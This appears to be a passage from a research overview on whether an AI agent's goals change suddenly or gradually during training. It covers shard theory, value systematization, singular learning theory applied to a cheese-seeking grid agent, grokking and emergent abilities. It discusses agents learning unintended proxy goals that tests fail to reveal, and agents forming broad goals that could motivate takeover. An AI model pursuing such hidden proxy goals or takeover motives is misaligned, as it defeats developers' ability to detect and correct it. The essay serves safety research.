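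They could also influence the two tendencies separately. They recorded how the network's internal activity differed with and without cheese, and subtracted this difference while the network was running. This made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

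The eleven channels may only record where the cheese is, which an agent with one goal would also need to know. The agent's choices are better evidence that it has several goals, but they could also come from one objective that weighs nearby cheese against the corner. Udell would probably not object to that description, since Udell's overview treats shards as the form a utility function (a ranking of all possible outcomes) takes in an agent too limited to store the whole ranking.

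The study provides no evidence about how quickly the pulls toward cheese and toward the corner developed, because it examined only finished networks. The two pulls could have grown together over the 200 million time steps of training, or each could have appeared within a short part of it. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, with cheese regions from one square to 15 by 15, but comparing them shows how the training mazes affected the finished networks, not the order of events in any one run.

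### Objections to shard theory

Shard theory is hard to test because its proponents have not precisely defined a shard or given a general procedure for finding one in a network. Critics worry that any strange behavior could be attributed to a strange shard. Defenders reply that the theory limits which contexts can trigger a behavior. On their account, people obey cruel orders from a man in a lab coat because deferring to authority has been rewarded in similar situations, so it would be surprising if they were just as obedient around a chihuahua. This is a fair reply about contexts, but the theory sets no comparable limit on how quickly a shard can take over, so it could accommodate a takeover in a hundred steps as easily as one in a million.

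Udell acknowledges an observation that might refute the theory. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. If a crude, inborn circuit assigns the credit, it is unclear why greater understanding should help. Udell also says the theory will probably turn out to be wrong, but that its competitors have little support either.

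Other critics dispute its account of human learning. Twin studies suggest that political attitudes are partly heritable, which seems hard to explain if, as the theory holds, genes supply only simple reward circuits and a way of learning. Defenders answer that genes could affect attitudes indirectly, by changing how well parts of the brain learn or how they are wired at birth. Mathematical ability, for example, also seems to be heritable, though presumably nobody is born with circuits for algebra. Critics also object that people set themselves explicit goals, such as paying attention to a dull lecture, and that this top-down control doesn't look like competition between learned responses. The genetic objection matters little for networks that start from random weights, but the one about explicit goals could matter a good deal for AI systems that make long plans.

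### How reflection could turn many values into one

An agent that starts with many values may not keep them. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis starts from much the same bundle of learned responses as Pope and Turner, and argues that a capable agent would combine them into one goal or a few.

Suppose training has given the agent a general ability to search for plans. Connecting this ability directly to the training objective would bypass the responses the agent learned earlier, which contain most of what it knows about how to act. The agent would perform worse, so small gradient steps won't create that connection. Instead, the old responses supply the problems for the search to solve. The agent can also use its search ability on itself, by observing when each response occurs and working out what it usually achieves. Each response then becomes an explicit goal for some range of situations.

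The agent next looks for broader goals behind these. For example, someone who recoils from murder may conclude that they really dislike people dying, and may then be willing to kill a serial killer. Ruthenis also describes a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. Once he decides that he values status, he would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. In both cases the broader goal replaces the ones it came from. Other preferences, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, may never combine.

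The result can depend on the order in which this happens. For example, someone who likes pictures of spiders and facts about them, but lives where there are few spiders, might conclude "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of them, they might discover that they are afraid of being near one, and may decide to like spiders from a distance. Someone who had all three reactions from the start might just have found spiders interesting but unpleasant.

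In Ruthenis's account, all of this happens while the agent is thinking, without any gradient steps. An agent could go from many goals to one during a single long task without its weights changing. Carlsmith's point that such conclusions don't last unless training reinforces them applies here too. But Ruthenis suggests that a very capable model with fixed weights might correct its early mistakes and arrive at the same combination whatever it read first. If so, the model could reach the same goal again in each long task, although no checkpoint would show a change.

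Reflection could also be slow. An agent may combine its values a few at a time, and people often take decades to do this. A new goal might not be visible in familiar situations either. Udell describes reflection as a search for one rule that satisfies every shard in the contexts where that shard is active. Two rules can do this and still lead to completely different actions elsewhere, so an agent that switched between them would behave as before until it met a new situation.

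Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire far-reaching goals that would give it a reason to take over. The idea concerns what the agent's values become, so it is compatible with sudden or gradual change.

How many goals an agent has and how quickly they change are therefore separate questions. The table below shows the main authors' positions on both. Pope, Turner and Udell are in the gradual column because their accounts imply gradual change, though none of them gives a rate. Mini and colleagues belong in the bottom row, but their results don't support either column over the other. Ruthenis and Ngo describe a move from the bottom row toward the top one but don't say how fast it happens. Carlsmith leaves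 both questions open.

| | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| **One goal** | *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*: a simple planning circuit takes over quickly | Hubinger and colleagues: small gradient steps adjust the goal until it freezes. Hubinger's 2022 talk: a new circuit slowly takes control from older proxies |
| **Many values** | No clear advocate, though a shard that earns more reward can take over quickly after a long wait | Pope and Turner, Udell: reinforcement strengthens and extends many shards |

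## The case for change in stages, and a test on an agent that switches targets

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, describes models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. It suggests that learning proceeds in stages. The learner stays with one kind of solution for a while, then moves to a more complex kind that does better in training. This could happen whether an agent has one goal or many shards, because the theory describes regions of parameter space and doesn't depend on how a network represents goals.

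### Why the favored solution can switch

The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which never settles on a single network. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and turns this into a posterior distribution as data come in. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where each piece of data is one episode. They score a policy by its regret, G, which is the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the policy's own. After n episodes, the posterior probability of a parameter setting w is proportional to

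φ(w) · exp(−n · G_n(w))

Here φ(w) is the prior and G_n(w) is the regret of w as estimated from the n episodes.

In simple statistical models, the posterior forms a single bell-shaped peak that narrows around the best parameters as data accumulate. In a neural network, different regions of parameter space can hold different kinds of solution. A Bayesian phase transition occurs when most of the posterior probability moves from one region to another around a particular number of data points, n.

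To compare two regions, we add up the posterior weight in each. The negative logarithm of this total is the region's free energy, F, so a region with low free energy has high probability. For large n,

F ≈ nG + λ log n

The term nG is the penalty for doing badly. It grows in proportion to n, the number of episodes, so even a small regret eventually produces a large penalty. The term λ log n is the penalty for complexity, and it grows much more slowly. Here λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

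The LLC, λ, measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set for a solution to work. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose regret is within ε of the solution's is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. Halving ε halves this volume if λ is 1, but leaves only about a thousandth of it if λ is 10. A single parameter w contributes 1/2 to λ if regret rises as w², and 1/4 if it rises as w⁴, which is flatter near zero. A parameter that doesn't affect regret contributes nothing, so a huge network can have a low LLC. The logarithm in the formula comes from the same volume. After n episodes, the posterior is concentrated on settings with extra regret of at most about 1/n. Their volume is about n^−λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

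Now suppose one solution is simple but has higher regret, and another is complex but has lower regret. Let δG be the difference in regret and δλ the difference in LLC, both positive. The free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one is

n · δG − δλ · log n

For small n this is negative and the simple solution has more of the probability. The two are level at the critical sample size n*, where

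n* / log n* = δλ / δG

If δλ is 98 and δG is 0.01, the ratio is 9,800 and n* is about 114,000 episodes. The switch is fast because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The complex solution's share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% within about 480 episodes, less than 0.5% of the episodes seen by then. If δG were half as large, the switch would come at about 243,000 episodes.

The formula leaves out all terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior, and a different prior can delay a transition or remove it. Elliott and colleagues' proof also requires that no episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment contains no chance events and the network can represent an optimal policy. Solutions that are only locally optimal must meet a further condition, which would need checking case by case.

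The formula worked well in a case small enough to check. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Its solutions form regular polygons when plotted. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

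### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on an agent, the "mouse", that moves up, down, left or right in an open 11-by-11 grid. An episode ends when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese or runs out of time. Reaching cheese on step T earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so each step of delay slightly reduces the reward. The task is a simplified version of one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025).

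The main setting is the mixing parameter α, the probability that the cheese appears in a random square. Otherwise, the cheese is in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is therefore a proxy goal that fails more often as α rises. The mouse is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by a basic form of reinforcement learning. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly at every checkpoint.

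For values of α between 0.4 and 0.7, the mouse typically went through three phases, with long plateaus in regret and fairly rapid transitions between them. The LLC estimates in the table come from 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, at six checkpoints in each phase.

| Phase | What the mouse does | How much randomly placed cheese it reaches | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | Some of the cheese that lies above it or to its left | 28 (6) |
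| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, going through the cheese if possible | 29% | 126 (47) |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | All of it | 329 (85) |

The 29% follows from the geometry of the grid. A shortest route to the top-left corner can pass through the cheese only if the cheese is no lower than the mouse and no farther right, which is true of 4,235 of the 14,520 combinations.

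A computer assigned the phases by comparing the mouse's action probabilities in all 14,520 combinations with the policies that define each phase. A checkpoint belonged to a phase if its distance from that phase's policies was less than 15% of the maximum. The number of checkpoints between the corner and cheese phases stayed within 25% of its original value for thresholds from 8% to 16%. The start of the corner phase depended more on the threshold.

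At each transition, regret fell and the LLC rose, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They rejected the hypothesis that the two change in a fixed proportion from phase to phase (p ≈ 0.0001), so the LLC estimate isn't just regret with its sign reversed. The overall size of the network's weights rose steadily through training, without a staircase, so the LLC isn't simply a measure of weight size either.

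The move from the up-or-left phase to the corner phase came at a predictable time. The researchers fitted the number of gradient steps it took with

−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

and the error was at most about 9%. With α = 0.6, this gives about 740 steps for γ = 0.97 and 990 for γ = 0.98. The effect of γ makes sense. In the up-or-left phase, a mouse on the top row still tries to move up half the time and bumps into the wall. The closer γ is to 1, the less these delays cost, so the mouse gains less by heading straight for the corner.

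With γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse skipped the corner phase in every run and went directly from up-or-left to the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, it did so in some runs. A mouse trained with α = 1 has no reason to favor the corner, and one trained with α = 0 never learns to look for cheese elsewhere. The stages therefore depend on the training settings, and a developer who saw a corner phase might not see one again after a small change to the discount factor.

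### Refinement or replacement

Elliott and colleagues contrast their account with what they call the standard view, which they think most people hold implicitly. In that view, later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and an agent still behaves imperfectly at the end of training because of poor optimization or too little computing power. Elliott and colleagues argue instead that early and late policies can differ qualitatively, and that a transition can change the underlying algorithm. They think an agent may behave imperfectly because a simpler solution has lower free energy than the optimal one, given the data so far.

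This has an uncomfortable consequence for designers who rely on training to get close enough to an optimal policy. A simpler policy with an unintended goal can win whenever

δλ > (n / log n) · δG

In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse would have gone to the corner instead of the cheese if training had stopped at 2,000 gradient steps. They suggest that the same trade-off might lead a model of human preferences to learn "longer answers are better" instead of what makes an answer good. They say it might also favor agents that acquire resources in every environment, if that is simpler than tailoring behavior to each one. These suggestions are speculative, and the mouse experiment doesn't test them.

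The mouse's behavior fits the standard view rather well. In the corner phase, it still moves only up or left, but chooses between them more sensibly. When it starts to seek the cheese, its behavior stays the same in the 29% of positions where it was already reaching the cheese and changes only in the rest. A few runs also had an intermediate phase in which the mouse behaved optimally only when the cheese was on one side of it, for example never to its right, which covers 54% of positions. Cheese-seeking in those runs could have spread from 29% of positions to 54% and then to all of them, much as a shard theorist would expect. To find out whether the network replaced its algorithm or extended it, someone would have to examine its parts at successive checkpoints, because an LLC for the whole network is only a single number.

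### What the transitions can miss

When α is 0, the cheese is always in the corner, and a mouse that takes the shortest route there has no regret. Training may include a transition from the up-or-left policy to this one, but no later transition shows that the mouse has learned the wrong goal. In the formula, δG is zero, so n* is infinite and the simpler policy remains favored however long training lasts.

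A weak signal is nearly as bad. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the corner policy's regret is about 0.37. Using the mean LLCs in the table, this gives an n* of about 4,600 episodes for the switch from corner to cheese. If α were 0.01 with the same LLCs, n* would be about 420,000. A developer who trained for fewer episodes than that would see a stable, competent agent and might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

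Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result without assuming anything about simplicity. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A corner-seeking policy can lose at most 1 in each level that separates the two goals. If a fraction α of training levels separates them, the policy loses at most α on average, so training may accept it whenever α ≤ ε.

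Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. For a corner-seeking mouse, these are levels with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of optimal on this objective is also within ε of optimal on any other mixture of the same levels. Existing methods only approximate this training. In experiments, these methods prevented corner-seeking more often than standard training did, but not always. The remedy also requires that designers can generate levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and can reward the right behavior in them.

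Elliott and colleagues found a hint that one could detect a switch of goal without levels that distinguish the two goals. They took networks trained with α above 0 and re-estimated their LLCs using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse both have zero regret. The estimates still often spiked or changed slope when the mouse switched goals, but they varied much more than the original ones, both within and between runs.

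Transitions also don't account for all the change inside the network. In every run, the network's parameters drifted during the cheese phase, gradually lowering the LLC, while the mouse's policy stayed essentially the same. This is compatible with the free energy formula, since a lower λ reduces F if G stays fixed. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, in which noisy gradient steps among equally good solutions tend to move toward those that leave more directions free. This tendency becomes very strong near those solutions.

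The drift was harmless for the mouse because its policy was already close to optimal for every combination of mouse and cheese. It may be harmful in a system that faces situations outside its training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to work out a linear function from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its LLC fell and it kept improving on typical inputs, but it got worse on inputs with unusually large values. If a goal changed in this way, tests on familiar situations would show only improvement.

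The mouse's policies also may not be goals. In the up-or-left phase, a fixed rule explains everything the mouse does, so it is a device by Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. The cheese phase looks more like pursuit of a goal, since the mouse moves toward the cheese from every position. But the grid has no obstacles, so the mouse never has to move away from the cheese to reach it, and a habit of reducing the distance at each step would produce the same behavior. The corner phase is even more ambiguous because the behavior could come from two goals of unequal strength or from a rule about which of two buttons to press.

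Mazes would help separate these possibilities, because a mouse that wanted the cheese would go around a wall to reach it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' original task uses mazes, and Elliott and colleagues propose returning to them to study behavior in unfamiliar situations. Until someone does this, the experiment is better evidence that policies can change in stages than that goals can.

### A posterior is not a training run

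The most serious objection to applying the theory is that it describes a Bayesian posterior, which covers all parameter settings at once, while a training run follows one path through them in small steps. The posterior's probability can shift to a distant region as soon as the free energy there is lower, but gradient descent can reach that region only by passing through the settings in between. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the founding outline of a research program based on the theory, acknowledges that a single training run can't have a phase transition in the physicist's sense. But it conjectures that most of the sudden changes people see in training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. It also says the program could fail if most structure forms gradually.

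Chen and colleagues write that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. In their toy network, for example, the posterior switched from pentagons to hexagons almost exactly when the theory predicted, but they never saw gradient descent make that switch. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever a training run moves from one solution to another, there is also a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and was inconclusive for those two.

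Elliott and colleagues accept that the exact relationship between Bayesian learning and training is an open problem. They treat Bayesian learning as a simplified model of training and test predictions derived from it. They predicted that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC would rise during those drops, and both predictions held for the mouse.

This is a reasonable way to proceed, but the predictions are fairly easy to meet. Earlier studies had already found stages in deep reinforcement learning, and other theories predict them too. The prediction that the LLC will rise is more specific, but a policy that responds to the cheese in every position would unsurprisingly need more precise parameters than one that ignores it.

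The formula also predicts the timing of the mouse's switch poorly. It predicts a switch from corner to cheese at about 4,600 episodes, but the mouse in the example run was still going to the corner after 2,000 gradient steps. Each step uses a batch of episodes, so even at three episodes per batch the mouse would already have seen 6,000. The timing of the earlier transition is also puzzling. Elliott and colleagues expect a higher α to give the mouse more reason to leave the up-or-left phase, but in their fitted equation, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the corner phase by about 140 steps.

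The LLC estimates may explain part of the mismatch. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, warn that nobody knows the true LLC of most networks, and that estimates are more reliable for telling which of two LLCs is larger than for giving their values. The method also assumes that the network is at a local minimum, where no small change to its parameters would improve it. This is unlikely in the middle of training. For example, a mouse in the corner phase would earn more if it became slightly more likely to step onto the cheese when it was in the next square.

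This example suggests that the plateau could instead come from a lack of exploration. A mouse that almost never moves right or down will rarely find cheese in those directions, so its training rarely reinforces such moves. As with two competing shards, this produces a long wait and then a rapid rise, without any trade-off between regret and complexity. The Bayesian version of the theory largely avoids this problem because it reweights each past episode by how likely a candidate policy would have been to produce it. It can therefore evaluate policies that the mouse isn't following, as long as the mouse has some chance of making the same moves. Researchers could compare the two explanations by forcing the mouse to make random moves more often. If the mouse then left the corner phase much sooner, lack of exploration would probably be the main cause of the plateau.

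Several mathematical results link gradient descent to Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning but cites work by Khan and Rue that derives gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a standard argument comparing the noise from small random batches to heat. If that noise is similar in all directions and varies little between parameter settings, a long training run visits each setting about as often as a version of the posterior predicts. But this describes training after it has had time to explore, and a goal may change long before then.

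In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) drop some of the unrealistic assumptions. They find that late in training, gradient descent behaves locally like a modified posterior that gives more weight to regions gradient descent can easily reach. However, the derivation treats the LLC as roughly constant within each region, which they note tends to be true away from phase transitions. The result therefore applies to the plateaus and not to the jumps between them.

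### Stages in small transformers

Networks with no rewards or targets to pursue also develop in stages. In addition to the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training at the points where the LLC curve briefly leveled off. For the first 900 steps, the model learned to predict each token from the one before it. It then learned common sequences of three or four tokens, until about step 6,500. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it built a circuit that recognizes when a sequence is repeating and predicts what followed it last time. The researchers found no significant change in the final stage. Runs with different random seeds had similar stages.

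Some of these stages are gradual. The stage in which the regression transformer learned to use the examples in its input lasted from step 1,000 to step 40,000. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual, with only brief pauses between them. Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the same kind of language model. The curves for different heads were similar at first and gradually diverged as the heads developed different functions. A network can therefore pass through qualitatively different solutions, as the theory suggests, while spending most of its training moving between them.

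## Whether sudden behavior means a sudden change inside

Whether a training run seems to have stages depends on what researchers plot. The mouse's policy, for example, stayed the same throughout its cheese phase while its network's parameters kept drifting. Behavior can also change within a short window while the quantities behind it change at a steady rate, so a sudden change in behavior is not enough to show that a model's goal changed suddenly.

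### Steady selection and fast takeover

Suppose an agent acts on a new goal in 0.1% of episodes, and each training step multiplies the odds of this, p/(1 − p), by e^0.05, or about 1.05. After t steps,

log(p / (1 − p)) = −6.91 + 0.05t

The log-odds rise in a straight line, but the probability p takes about 94 steps to reach 10% and only 88 more to reach 90%. It rises by about 0.005 percentage points in the first step and by 1.25 points per step near 50%, which is 250 times as fast, even though the pressure toward the new goal is the same throughout. Starting from 0.01% would add 46 steps before p reaches 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% would still take 88.

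This pattern follows from the replicator equation, which biologists first used to describe how types spread through a population. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes it as

d/dt log x_i = f_i − f̄

Here x_i is the share of behavior i, f_i is its payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff. With two behaviors, the log-odds of the first change at the rate f_1 − f_2, so they rise steadily while the payoffs stay fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the same equation describes some reinforcement learning rules in the limit of very small steps.

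A takeover looks steady on the log-odds scale only if training changes the log-odds by the same amount at each step. Other learning rules give different curves. In the earlier example of two competing shards, the agent rarely tried the new behavior at first, so the log-odds of that behavior barely rose for a long time, then rose faster.

Selection of this kind may matter for goals that start out very rare. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning would favor reasoning about reward. In the model, more diverse training allows such reasoning to start with a lower probability and still become dominant.

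### A weight that drifts and a choice that flips

A planner can change its behavior even more sharply, because it picks whichever option scores highest. Suppose it gives a proxy goal the weight w and the intended goal the weight 1 − w. Option A scores 10 on the proxy and 2 on the intended goal, while option B scores 3 and 8. The planner's totals are

A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

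The two are equal at w = 6/13, or about 0.46. Suppose training lowers w by 0.01 per checkpoint, from 0.60 to 0.45. The planner chooses A at the first 14 checkpoints and B at the last two. A's lead shrinks by 0.13 each time, but you can't see this in the planner's choices until it switches to B.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action, so the optimal policy jumps. When one action is clearly best, small changes usually have no effect. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent at position x earns a reward of cx, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 5 to 4 makes no difference, but changing it from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the policy.

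These results concern ideal policies, but a trained network that chooses with some randomness will change more gradually. If the planner used these totals as the scores in Brown and Young's formula, its probability of choosing A would fall from 86% to 46% over the same 16 checkpoints. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the curve almost a step again. As with shards, the change would come at different times in different situations. For example, if B scored only 4 on the intended goal, the planner would keep choosing A until w fell below 0.22.

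An agent's behavior can also change suddenly because it gains an ability, while its goal stays the same. The function encoder study describes an agent that can collect 10 points in an upper room, but only if it can outrun a treadmill. If its top speed rose slowly during training, it would start going to the upper room as soon as it became faster than the treadmill.

In the example with w, the goal's change can reasonably be called either sudden or gradual. The planner's ranking of A and B reversed between two checkpoints, while the strengths that determine the ranking moved by the same small amount as before. Researchers need the ranking to predict what the planner will do next time and the strengths to understand how training is changing it.

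### Grokking and hidden progress

We know the underlying quantity in these two examples because it was made up. Finding such a quantity in a real network takes much more work. The best-known attempt concerns grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing training examples to getting new ones right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly learned these but at first did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

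The researchers worked out how the finished network did this. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Its score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term equals 1 for the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, but an answer that comes close for one k generally does badly for others. Removing any one of these five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except these frequencies lowered it by 70%, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found the right algorithm.

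They then used two progress measures to look for the same algorithm at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on training pairs when the researchers remove only those frequencies. It stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Progress measures |
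|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

The general algorithm was growing for 8,000 epochs while the ordinary losses barely changed. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, seems to have driven the process. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favored it and eventually removed the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped during this removal. The networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure.

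Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual. This seems right about the growth of the algorithm, but some internal measures did change sharply. The total size of the weights dropped steeply during the final phase, and the weights quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. A sharp drop in loss also doesn't require memorization. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell sharply together some way into training.

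Both progress measures also depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. They show how the final algorithm grew, but could miss another one that the network developed for a while and then dropped.

A goal could grow in a similar way. In Hubinger's account, a new circuit develops alongside older proxies. The proxies might determine every action until the new circuit became strong enough to override them. But this is only an analogy, since a network that does modular addition has no goals in the relevant sense.

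### Other mismatches, and a case without one

Barez and colleagues describe more recent examples from language models and related networks. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, before that knowledge improved rapidly. Singh and colleagues (2024) studied attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Many heads developed this ability gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in performance. A researcher could therefore correctly report either gradual or sudden change, depending on whether they examined individual heads or overall performance.

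A model can also change inside while its behavior stays steady. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that other components can take over from those carrying out an algorithm while the algorithm stays the same. If goals worked this way, a detector that monitors particular components might signal a change of goal when the goal had not changed.

A model's internals sometimes change abruptly too. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of this drop, some attention heads quickly specialized in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The model's scores on a grammar test began to rise soon after. When the researchers suppressed this specialization throughout training, the model didn't acquire the more complex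 grammatical abilities. This is good evidence that an abrupt internal change made the later change in behavior possible.

They located each break with a formula. For a measured quantity f and a window of Δ steps, the break is the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This formula finds the point where the curve bends upward most sharply, but it returns a point even for smooth curves. In the constant-selection example, it places a break in the probability at about step 112 with a one-step window and at about step 101 with a 50-step window. On the log-odds scale, the formula gives zero everywhere, so it identifies no break. The formula can locate a break, but we need other evidence to show that the change was unusually fast.

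### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A smooth curve can also be the average of many abrupt changes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a task that has 500 subtasks. Each input contains a marker for the subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network has to predict whether the sum of three of those bits is odd or even. Each subtask uses its own three bits, so learning one doesn't directly solve another.

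Subtask k appeared with probability proportional to k^−1.4, so the first made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05%. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly.

The researchers explain the shape of the average loss curve with a simple model in which a network has either learned a skill or not. Once it has learned the n most common skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^−0.4. If learning time is inversely proportional to how often a skill comes up, the hundredth most common skill takes 631 times as long to learn as the most common one, and learning it lowers the average loss by only 1/631 as much. Late jumps would therefore be almost invisible in the average.

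*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model often accurately predicts how loss falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. One possible reason is that modern optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter, let networks learn rare skills faster than the model assumes.

The pattern is also less clear in ordinary text than in the 500 subtasks. Michaud and colleagues compared language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, as if the prediction depended on a single skill, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting these tokens requires many skills, though gradual learning of one skill could produce much the same result.

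Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate such skills within one run. They split the loss by example and also by direction in parameter space. For each example, the part of the change in loss that belongs to a direction is roughly

slope of the loss along the direction × distance moved along the direction

with a correction for curvature. They then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. On addition of three-digit numbers, ordinary loss curves separated the examples by the position of the digit. Splitting the curves by direction also revealed when the network learned to carry a digit.

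The method found breakthroughs in parts of the run where the ordinary loss was flat. This supports the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt changes. However, searching over many examples and directions also makes it more likely that some steep curves will turn up by chance. A match with a recognizable skill, such as carrying in arithmetic, is therefore more convincing evidence of a real change than the steepness of the curve.

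Averaging over training runs can hide jumps as well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to cases where runs with different random seeds fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without. If ten runs each switched to a new goal at a different time, their average would rise in ten small steps, though no single run changed that way.

### Jumps that come from the metric

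The opposite error is to see a jump where there was only steady improvement. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this error explains many reports of abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. If a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

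| Probability that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, while the score for complete answers rises by 5 points in the table's first step and 41 in its last. A test that counted an agent as pursuing a bad goal only if it completed a five-step plan would show the same pattern.

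Schaeffer and colleagues found that exact-answer accuracy on arithmetic seemed to jump as GPT-3 models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact answer and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. A larger test set also showed that small models did better than chance on arithmetic where they had seemed to fail completely. Similarly, an agent that acts on a new goal in 0.1% of episodes would show no sign of it in about nine out of ten tests of 100 episodes.

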